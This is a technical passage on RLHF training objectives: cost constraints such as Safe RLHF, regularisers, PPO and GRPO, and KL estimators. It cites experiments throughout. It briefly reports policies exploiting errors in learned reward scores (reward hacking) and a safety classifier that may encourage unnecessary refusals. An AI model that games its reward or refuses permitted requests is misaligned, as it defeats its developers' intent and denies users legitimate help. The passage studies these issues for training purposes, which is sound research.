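The right multiplier isn't known in advance, so training raises λ while the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. Suppose λ starts at zero, and each step finds the best policy for the current λ, then adds five times the excess cost to λ. At first C has a probability of 0.343, so λ becomes 0.71. The next two steps raise it to 0.73 and then to almost 0.74. With a factor of 20, the first step raises λ to 2.86, C's probability drops to 3%, and the next step returns λ to zero. λ then alternates between these two values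 forever. Real training changes the policy only slightly between updates of λ, but the size of these updates must still be chosen carefully.

### Safe RLHF and its cost model

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, built their method around this kind of limit. A limit of "at most zero" has meaning only if zero has a fixed place on the scale. Ordinary comparisons can't fix that place, because they determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

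They obtained the zero point from an extra label. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to animal abuse. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The cost model's loss for a pair, with $y_1$ the more harmful response, is

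$$-\log \sigma\big(c(y_1) - c(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1\, c(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2\, c(y_2)\big),$$

where $s$ is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms amount to comparing each response with an imaginary one that sits exactly on the border of safety and has a cost of zero. Harmful responses therefore tend to get positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

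The team first wrote the limit as a condition on every possible response. Since reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, they settled for a limit on the average. They estimated the average cost from recent responses and updated the multiplier by

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k \big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big),$$

which keeps it positive. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They also divided the objective by $1 + \lambda$, so that a large multiplier wouldn't produce large updates, and attached half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. One consequence is that the penalty, measured against the reward, becomes $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$. It is twice as strong at λ = 3 as at λ = 1, so a policy that breaks the limit is also held closer to the reference model.

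Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model that gave harmful and harmless answers about equally often. From the second round, they also attacked the model and added the prompts that succeeded to the training data. The share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness, which would normally correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

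Each round brought new prompts, new labels and new reward and cost models, so the whole change can't be attributed to the multiplier. A more direct test compared it with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 5 and above, or 0.5 and below, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

That result is a little puzzling, because the constrained optimum is also the optimum of a weighted sum for one particular weight. Perhaps the right weight lay between those tested. Alternatively, because training never quite reaches the optimum, a weight that changes during training may lead to better policies than any constant one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

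Safe RLHF was developed on the first generation of Llama models, but later work still uses it as a baseline. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new optimiser on the same objective, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released, but its policy has only 70 million parameters.

### Other ways to enforce the limit

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for needing a lot of memory and computation to train three models (reward, cost and policy). Adjusting the multiplier λ during training also risks instability. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this risk by finding λ before training starts.

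They use the fact that the best objective for each λ has a formula. In the notation used here, it is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}\big] + \lambda d.$$

This function is convex, and the right multiplier λ minimises it. In the example, the function is 0.768 at λ = 0, 0.718 at λ = 0.74 and 0.816 at λ = 2. The inner average is over the reference model's responses, so a developer can sample and score them once, solve for λ, and then run ordinary preference training on $r - \lambda c$. The developer can reuse the stored scores for other limits and other values of β.

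Huang and colleagues state the limit as an improvement over the reference model instead of an absolute cost. Any constant added to the cost of every response to a prompt then cancels, so the cost model no longer needs a true zero. They used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to predict how much safer a model would become at different multipliers, and the trained models came close to the predictions.

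The method depends on the reference model's samples including the kinds of responses the trained policy might give. A harmful response that the reference model writes once in 10,000 attempts would be missing from 128 samples about 99% of the time. If that response has a high enough reward for the trained policy to favour it, the estimated multiplier will be too low.

Dhillon and colleagues replace the learned multiplier with a logarithmic barrier. Let $z$ be the expected cost minus the limit, so that $z$ is negative when the policy is within the limit. They add $-\mu \log(-z)$ to the loss, which rises steeply as $z$ approaches zero, and switch to a straight line very near the limit so that the loss stays finite beyond it. They gradually reduce $\mu$ during training. For A, B and C at β = 1, the barrier would keep C at about 12% when $\mu = 0.1$ and at about 19% when $\mu = 0.01$, so C approaches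 the 20% limit from below. The slope of the barrier acts as the multiplier, so there is no separate learning rate for λ.

Dhillon and colleagues minimise the instruction-tuning loss and treat the preference scores as minimum requirements, without a KL penalty or a reference model in memory. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a learned multiplier was extremely sensitive to its learning rate and exceeded the requirements, somewhat reducing task performance. The instruction-tuning loss was at least 0.822 with learned multipliers and between 0.804 and 0.820 with barriers. These differences are small compared with the spread of 0.3 across test examples, and Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is not guaranteed for a network of this kind.

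A fixed weight can also work if it applies only above the limit. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) subtract $\lambda \max(\mathbb{E}[c] - d,\, 0)$ from the objective. In the example, any λ above 0.74 then gives exactly the constrained policy. Overestimating the weight is therefore much less harmful than in an ordinary weighted sum, where a weight of 5 would push C down to 0.35% instead of leaving it at 20%. Their guarantee requires λ to be at least the largest possible reward divided by the largest acceptable violation, which is 200 for a reward of 2 and a violation of 0.01. In practice they use a moderate value and rely on experiments instead.

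They also criticise the cost model of Safe RLHF. Comparing two safe responses raises the cost of the slightly less safe one, and they argue that such comparisons can outnumber the safety labels and push a safe response's cost above zero. Six responses give 15 pairs and only six labels. But Dai and colleagues' loss includes both responses' labels for every pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons.

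Their examples are more persuasive. In one, a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, and the older cost model rated a response unsafe even though it advised calling a locksmith or waiting. Pandit and colleagues use a plain safety classifier instead, and report that people preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues had also tried a classifier but found it much less effective than their cost model. The two classifiers were trained on different data, which may explain the disagreement. The newer one treats any information that could be used maliciously as unsafe, whatever the user's intention, so it may well encourage unnecessary refusals.

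*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights. Presumably, a developer could then change the cost limit without retraining, but each answer would take more computation.

### What a limit on the average permits

A limit on average cost doesn't distinguish between a policy that gives one answer in five a cost of 1 and a policy that gives one answer in a thousand a cost of 200. Both average 0.2 if their other answers have zero cost, but the second could be far worse. When safe responses have negative costs, as in Safe RLHF, many very safe answers can also offset a few dangerous ones.

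The average also runs over prompts, so the strictness of the limit depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten is a dangerous request and the policy always complies, at a cost of 1 each time. Its average cost is 0.1, which satisfies the limit of 0.2, and the multiplier falls to zero.

Dhillon and colleagues discuss two stricter forms of constraint. The first limits the cost of every response, which would remove C altogether but is hard to achieve in practice. The second, a chance constraint, limits how often the cost may exceed some value. It is easier to handle because a probability is the average of a variable that equals 1 when the cost is too high and 0 otherwise. The limit in the running example is already a chance constraint, since C is the only costly answer. However, a chance constraint treats a cost just above the threshold the same as an enormous one.

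A different method, HC-RLHF, requires high confidence that the average cost is within the limit. This guards against errors in estimating the average from a sample, but not against rare severe harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, which instead compares the trained policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's, by sorting each model's costs from lowest to highest and comparing them position by position. Ideally the trained policy has the lower cost at every position. A developer can also give more weight to the highest costs. If all the weight falls on the worst 1%, the two policies with an average of 0.2 score 1 and 20.

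The constraint Chittepu and colleagues train with is weaker than this ideal. It adds up the amounts by which the policy improves on the reference model at each position and requires the total to reach a certain size, but it doesn't subtract the amounts by which the policy is worse at other positions. For example, a reference model might have a cost of 1 in half its answers and 0 in the rest, and a policy a cost of 50 in one answer out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. The policy's improvements total 0.49, so it could pass even though its average cost is the same and its highest cost is far greater. They nevertheless report safer answers than Safe RLHF produces, including on harmful requests from a different test set, with comparable helpfulness.

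### Pretraining text

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the KL penalty remains the most widely used regulariser as of 2026, while many others are used to train one model but not its successor.

Ouyang and colleagues added a pretraining term, $-\gamma \log \pi(z)$ for passages $z$ of ordinary text, to InstructGPT's loss to remedy its lower scores on public language tests. The KL penalty protects against such declines only indirectly, because it compares the trained and reference models on responses to the training prompts. If those prompts include no translation requests, the penalty does not directly measure a decline in translation. Ouyang and colleagues found that mixing in pretraining text worked better than raising the KL coefficient β.

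Shenfeld and others, whose results Lambert summarises, found that a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task's training prompts, predicted how much it forgot of earlier tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A stronger KL penalty should therefore reduce forgetting, but it also gives up reward on every prompt, including those where the drift was wanted.

The pretraining term requires pretraining data, extra computation at each step and another coefficient to tune. Dai and colleagues had no access to Llama's pretraining text, so they used Alpaca's instruction data instead, lowering γ from 8 to 2 and then 1 over the three rounds. Training on instruction data preserves the model's ability to follow instructions, but it may do less to preserve abilities those data don't cover. Direct alignment losses can also include a similar likelihood term on preferred responses.

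### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus subtracts $\mu H(\pi)$ from the loss, where $H$ is the entropy of the policy. It is meant to stop the policy from settling on a few responses too early, after which it would no longer sample the alternatives and could not learn that some of them are better. Combined with the KL penalty, it changes the optimum to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\mu)}\; e^{r(y)/(\beta+\mu)}.$$

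With β and μ both equal to 1, the bonus changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 to 0.31, 0.36 and 0.34. The effect looks harmless when all three answers are sensible.

The problem is the exponent on the reference probability. If we add a million meaningless strings, each with a reference probability of $10^{-12}$ and a reward of −5, their combined probability without the bonus is about three in a billion. With the bonus, the exponent turns each reference probability into $10^{-6}$, and the policy produces gibberish about 3% of the time. Xiao and colleagues encountered a more severe form of this problem when they dropped the reference model's preferences entirely. A small μ avoids most of the problem but also adds little variety.

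### Length penalties

A length penalty adds $\mu\,|y|$ to the loss, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens or words. It counteracts the padding that results when the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers. In the earlier example of factual questions, one reward that fitted the data gave 0.5 for each correct point and 0.5 for each 50 words. A penalty of 0.01 per word exactly cancels the reward for length and leaves only the reward for correct points.

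But if the annotators wanted longer answers, the length penalty removes something they valued. It also penalises every word equally, whether the user asked for a date or a full recipe. Choosing the penalty's weight, μ, requires judging how much of the preference for length was a mistake, and the comparisons alone can't show this. SimPO, a direct alignment method, instead corrects for length in its implicit reward.

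No choice of μ can express a wish for answers of moderate length, since a constant charge per word always pushes in one direction. Constraints can. Dhillon and colleagues set a lower and an upper limit on the average length, with one barrier for each:

| Required average length (tokens) | Average length after training | Instruction-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 0.805 |
| 50 to 75 | 64.4 | 0.807 |
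| 75 to 100 | 88.2 | 0.808 |
| 100 to 125 | 111.7 | 0.810 |

The loss hardly changed. These limits also apply only to the average, so individual answers could still be much shorter or longer.

### The full loss

With every term included, the loss for a policy π is

$$
\begin{aligned}
L(\pi, \lambda) ={}& \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]}_{\text{reward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}_{\text{divergence penalty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big)}_{\text{cost relative to its limit}} \\[4pt]
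&+\; \underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}[-\log \pi(z)]}_{\text{pretraining text}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mu_H\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]}_{\text{entropy bonus}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mu_L\,\mathbb{E}\,|y|}_{\text{length penalty}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The averages without a subscript are over prompts and the policy's responses, and $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the collection of ordinary text. Developers choose β, γ, $\mu_H$, $\mu_L$ and the limit $d$. Training changes the policy to lower the loss and adjusts λ to raise it, so λ rises as long as the expected cost exceeds $d$. For the constrained policy in the running example, without the terms on the second line, the reward term contributes −0.86, the divergence term contributes 0.14, and the cost term contributes 0 because the expected cost equals $d$, giving a loss of −0.72.

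## Optimising the objective by reinforcement learning

The KL-regularised optimum takes only a few lines of arithmetic when there are three possible responses, but real tasks have far too many responses for that. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write continuations of only 24 tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{113}$ of them. Reinforcement learning works from samples instead. The policy generates some responses, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In Ziegler's runs, the policy generated two million responses.

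### One training step

Leaving out costs and further regularisers, the objective for one prompt is the average of a penalised reward,

$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Training needs to know how this average changes with the network's weights. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\, R(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

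This is the policy gradient. Because it is an average over the policy's own responses, a handful of samples is enough to estimate it.

The calculation treats $R(y)$ as a fixed number, although it contains $\pi$. The omitted term is $-\beta$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, and that average is always zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

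For the same reason, we can subtract a baseline from every reward without changing the average gradient, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, $\hat{A}$. Subtracting a baseline makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. If a reward model scored responses A, B and C at 5, 6 and 7, an update without a baseline would raise the probability of whichever response the policy sampled, even A.

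Suppose that training has moved the policy from its original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, with β = 1. The average penalised reward is 0.76, which serves as the baseline:

| Response | Reward | Log-ratio to reference | Penalised reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.05 |
| C | 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

The penalty has nearly closed the gap between the responses' rewards. A gets a bonus because the policy now produces it less often than the reference model does, and C loses more than half its reward. C still has a positive advantage, so the next update raises its probability slightly. At the optimum, all three penalised rewards equal 0.77, the advantages are zero and the policy stops changing.

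A response is a sequence of tokens, and the update adjusts the probability of each one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, implementations usually add the reward model's score at the last token and subtract β times each token's log-ratio from that token's reward.

### PPO's clip and GRPO's group average

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several updates from each batch of samples. Ziegler's team, for example, went through each batch four times. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. PPO therefore weights each token's advantage by the ratio $\rho_t = \pi(y_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)$, where both probabilities depend on the preceding text, and maximises

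$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Let ε be 0.2 and treat each answer as a single token. If C has a positive advantage and a probability of 0.10 under the old policy, the objective rises until C's probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If A has a negative advantage and an old probability of 0.60, the objective rises as A's probability falls to 0.48 and is flat below that. When an update moves a probability the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term. If A's probability rises to 0.80, the objective uses the full ratio of 1.33, so the gradient still lowers A's probability.

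On seven simulated robotics tasks, training with clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training without any limit on the updates gave an average of −0.39.

PPO normally gets its baseline from a value network, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out two drawbacks: the value network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token has a score. It introduces group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

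$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a group of four contains A twice, B once and C once, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.83. The advantages are −0.90 for each A, 0.30 for B and 1.51 for C. The full objective applies PPO's clip and subtracts the KL penalty separately:

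$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} \Big\{ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} \hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t} \Big\}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the divergence at token $t$ of that response. DeepSeekMath trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses per question and β = 0.04. The model reached 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

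Subtracting the group average removes the unknown constant that a reward model adds for each prompt, so it suits rewards learned from comparisons. Dividing by the standard deviation can make the update treat tiny differences, possibly just errors in the reward model, as large ones. For example, rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 give exactly the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 2. If all the responses score the same, the group provides no information.

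*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives that, when answers are either right or wrong, this division makes GRPO on average maximise $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a question the policy gets right half the time and about 10 for one it gets right 1% of the time.

### Close to the last policy, or close to the reference model

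PPO's clip and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes, but they compare it with different models. The clip uses $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which developers replace with the current policy before each new batch, so it limits the change in each batch but not the total change over training. If C's probability starts at 0.10 and rises by a factor of 1.2 in each batch, it reaches 0.62 after ten batches without leaving the permitted range. The KL penalty uses the reference model, which normally stays fixed, so it determines where training should end up, but it gives little protection against a single badly estimated update.

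Published descriptions sometimes confuse the clip with the KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. *DeepTool* (2026), on training models to use tools, presents the clip as a way to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy, but sets the KL coefficient to zero. Schulman's team also tested a KL penalty in place of the clip. That penalty measured divergence from the previous policy, so its best average score, 0.74, is not evidence about the value of a reference model.

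A training run can use either constraint without the other. *DeepSeekMath* used only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the clip had no effect, but the penalty towards the reference model still applied. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a small-scale experiment, also used one update per batch but had no reference model, so neither constraint applied.

### Estimating the divergence

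The KL divergence between two language models is an average over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly. It can be estimated from sampled responses by adding up the log-ratios of their tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\Big]$$

Two estimators are in common use. With $w_t = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)/\pi(y_t)$ for a sampled token, they are

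$$\mathrm{K1}_t = -\log w_t, \qquad \mathrm{K3}_t = w_t - 1 - \log w_t.$$

K1 is the log-ratio. K3, which John Schulman proposed in an online note, adds $w_t - 1$ to it. The average of $w_t$ under the policy is $\sum \pi \cdot \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi = \sum \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = 1$, so the added term averages to zero and K3 remains unbiased.

For the policy that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, K1 is −0.69, 0.29 and 1.10, and K3 is 0.31, 0.04 and 0.43. Both average 0.24, the true divergence, but K1 has a standard deviation of 0.70 and K3 only 0.17. Like the divergence itself, K3 is also never negative. These properties made it popular, and DeepSeekMath uses it in the GRPO objective.

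### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, not its value. When the weights change, the average of an estimate changes in two ways. The policy samples different responses, and the estimate for each response changes too. If $k(y)$ is the estimate,

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[k(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k(y)\big].$$

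Developers can put the penalty in the reward or in the loss, and each choice gives only one of these terms. PPO implementations such as InstructGPT's subtract the penalty from the reward, so the policy gradient treats it as a fixed score and includes only the first term. GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss. Automatic differentiation then gives only the second term, because it cannot differentiate through the sampling.

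For K1, the second term is the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, which is zero. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss gives no penalty on average and only adds noise. For K3, neither term is zero, so neither placement alone gives the correct gradient.

The table shows the average gradient of the penalty with respect to each response's logit, the score that the network converts into a probability. The policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A negative gradient means that the penalty pushes the response's probability up.

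| Estimator and placement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct gradient) | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The two K3 rows add up to the correct gradient, so using K3 in both the loss and the reward would also work. Using it only in the loss gives a gradient in roughly the right direction, but using it only in the reward moves A's probability the wrong way. A is already rarer than in the reference model, and because K3 is positive for departures in either direction, it lowers A's reward and makes A rarer still.

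Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects differentiate such estimates. They show that when the policy makes a single choice, differentiating K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL. Combining this term with a reward leads to the forward-KL optimum, which at β = 1 gives C more probability than the intended optimum does.

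They call this regularising effect incidental. We could multiply K3's added term, $w - 1$, by any number without biasing the estimate, but this would change the strength of the penalty by the same factor. They also describe K2, half the square of the log-ratio. It gives a biased estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it gives the correct gradient for a single choice.

In text generation, each token affects the ones after it, so an early token can lead to a continuation to which the reference model assigns very low probability. Including K1 in the reward penalises the early token for this later divergence, whereas a penalty computed separately for each token in the loss does not.

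### What Shah and colleagues found in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reward came from checking the final answer, not from learned preferences. They sampled five responses per question and used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other four.

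Training with K1 in the loss should have behaved like training with no penalty, and in some runs it did. Other runs became unstable, probably because of the added noise. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether the run at 0.1 was stable. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β in both models. Shah's team suggest that K3's high bias and variance caused the collapse, and the push in the wrong direction on rare responses may also contribute.

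Training was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward gave better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, scores with K1 in the reward were on average 6.21% higher, in relative terms, on two mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%). In a shorter Qwen comparison at β = 0.1, K3 in both the reward and the loss, which also has the correct gradient, beat K3 in the loss alone.

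The bias may not explain the whole difference. In both stable configurations, a smaller β gave better results, so any method that restrains the policy less at the same β would have an advantage. K3 in the loss kept Qwen closer to its starting point, as measured by the forward KL. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't explain the gap. Comparing the methods at equal divergence, rather than equal β, would be more informative. In another test, on predicting the inputs or outputs of code, training with no penalty did best.

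The results also don't automatically carry over to GRPO. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that subtracting the penalty from the reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts the objective. If every response in a group is correct, only the penalty differs between them, and the division scales those differences to a standard deviation of one, however small β is. RLOO has no such division, so Shah's on-policy runs avoided the problem. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes computing the advantages from the original rewards and then subtracting β times the log-ratios of the current and all later tokens. In the paper's main large-model setting, this raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

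Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, oppose penalising tokens for later divergence. They argue that this is unhelpful for long chains of reasoning, particularly when the reward is reliable, and recommend a token-by-token penalty in the loss with a corrected gradient. Response length could explain some of the disagreement, since Shah's mathematics runs limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Neither set of experiments settles the question for preference training, where the reward is less reliable.

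### Adjusting β during training

The right β is hard to know in advance. Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated InstructGPT's answers best with a coefficient between about 0.01 and 0.02, and poorly at both 0 and 2. Ziegler's team had a different difficulty: runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let β vary:

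$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

β rises when the divergence is above the target and falls when the divergence is below it. The clip limits each change to 2%, so β needs about 35 consecutive increases to double. The update works much like that of a Lagrange multiplier for a limit on expected cost.

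The controller can react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run in which β started at 0.05 and the reward began to fall partway through. By then the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. The paper proposes a rival to PPO, so the controller may not have been tuned as carefully as the proposed method.

### Reference models that move

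Developers can also change the reference model that the penalty compares the policy with. In an iterative version of GRPO, DeepSeekMath makes the current policy the new reference model at the start of each round. If every round reached its optimum and the reward stayed the same, each round would reweight the previous policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $n$ rounds would reweight the original reference model by $e^{nr/\beta}$. A single round with β divided by $n$ would give the same result.

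In practice, resetting the reference model seems to work better than lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference model and divided β by the round number. The schedule did better than a fixed β, but resets did better than both. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near a region, found in the previous round, where the reward model is reliable, which a smaller β doesn't ensure.

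He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combine the two kinds of closeness in one objective. It penalises divergence from both the initial model $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}] - \beta\big(\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\big)$$

They prove that this is equivalent to a single KL penalty whose reference model is proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\, \pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, which changes as the policy improves. They argue that ordinary PPO confines the policy to the overlap between a region around $\pi_0$ and a region around $\pi_t$, and that this overlap shrinks during training. Their argument seems somewhat overstated, because the region around $\pi_t$ moves with the policy.

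They compared the methods on Anthropic's helpfulness data with a learned reward, using 1,000 test prompts and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as the judge:

| Method | Average reward | Win rate against initial model | Win rate against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.070 | 80.87% | – |
| Both KL penalties, no clip | 9.522 | 88.40% | 58.52% |
| Both KL penalties and clip | 9.581 | 90.37% | 60.39% |

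A higher reward alone would be weak evidence for the method, because if we solve the objective exactly and repeat this until the policy stops changing, we get the ordinary optimum with a smaller coefficient, αβ. Both versions also reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence from the initial model, which is stronger evidence. He and colleagues then replace reinforcement learning with instruction tuning on the policy's own samples, weighting each sample by $(\pi_0/\pi_t)^{\alpha}\, e^{\hat{A}/\beta}$.

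Zhang and Ba use a reference model that follows the policy continuously. After each update, the reference model's weights become $\eta$ times their old values plus $1-\eta$ times the policy's weights, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. They show that, for stability, the product of the learning rate, β and a measure of how sharply the policy responds to changes in its weights must stay below $1+\eta$.

They combined this moving average with a better KL estimate, which is exact for the most likely next tokens and sampled for the rest. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9% with the combined method. A 3-billion-parameter model answering questions with a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents.

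Once the policy settles, the moving average catches up with it and the penalty disappears. The method therefore slows the policy's drift without setting a lasting limit on it. Such a limit matters less for these tasks because they have checkable answers, but a developer with an unreliable reward model would probably want one.

### Keeping or dropping the penalty

Many recent projects that train on checkable answers omit the KL penalty. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) drops it to avoid restricting the model's diversity and exploration. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits it for simplicity and to save memory. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, PPO needs the current policy, the reference model and a value network, while GRPO needs only the first two. Without the penalty, developers don't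 need the reference model either. Shah's team note that Prime-RL, a popular training library, appears to have removed the KL term from its loss.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of DeepSeek's large open models, keeps the penalty but corrects it by multiplying K3 by a ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the samples. Differentiating this product captures both parts of the gradient for each token. The correction matters most for tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference model. If a token is 1,000 times less likely, uncorrected K3 in the loss pushes its log-probability up with a weight of 999, compared with 6.9 for the correct gradient. The report also says that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in areas such as mathematics.

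The case for the penalty is stronger when the reward is learned, because the penalty discourages responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Even then, its benefits are uncertain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a larger β kept a small model closer to its reference but limited exploration. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so it restrains good changes as well as bad ones. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from another language model. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 did not stop the policy from exploiting errors in those scores.

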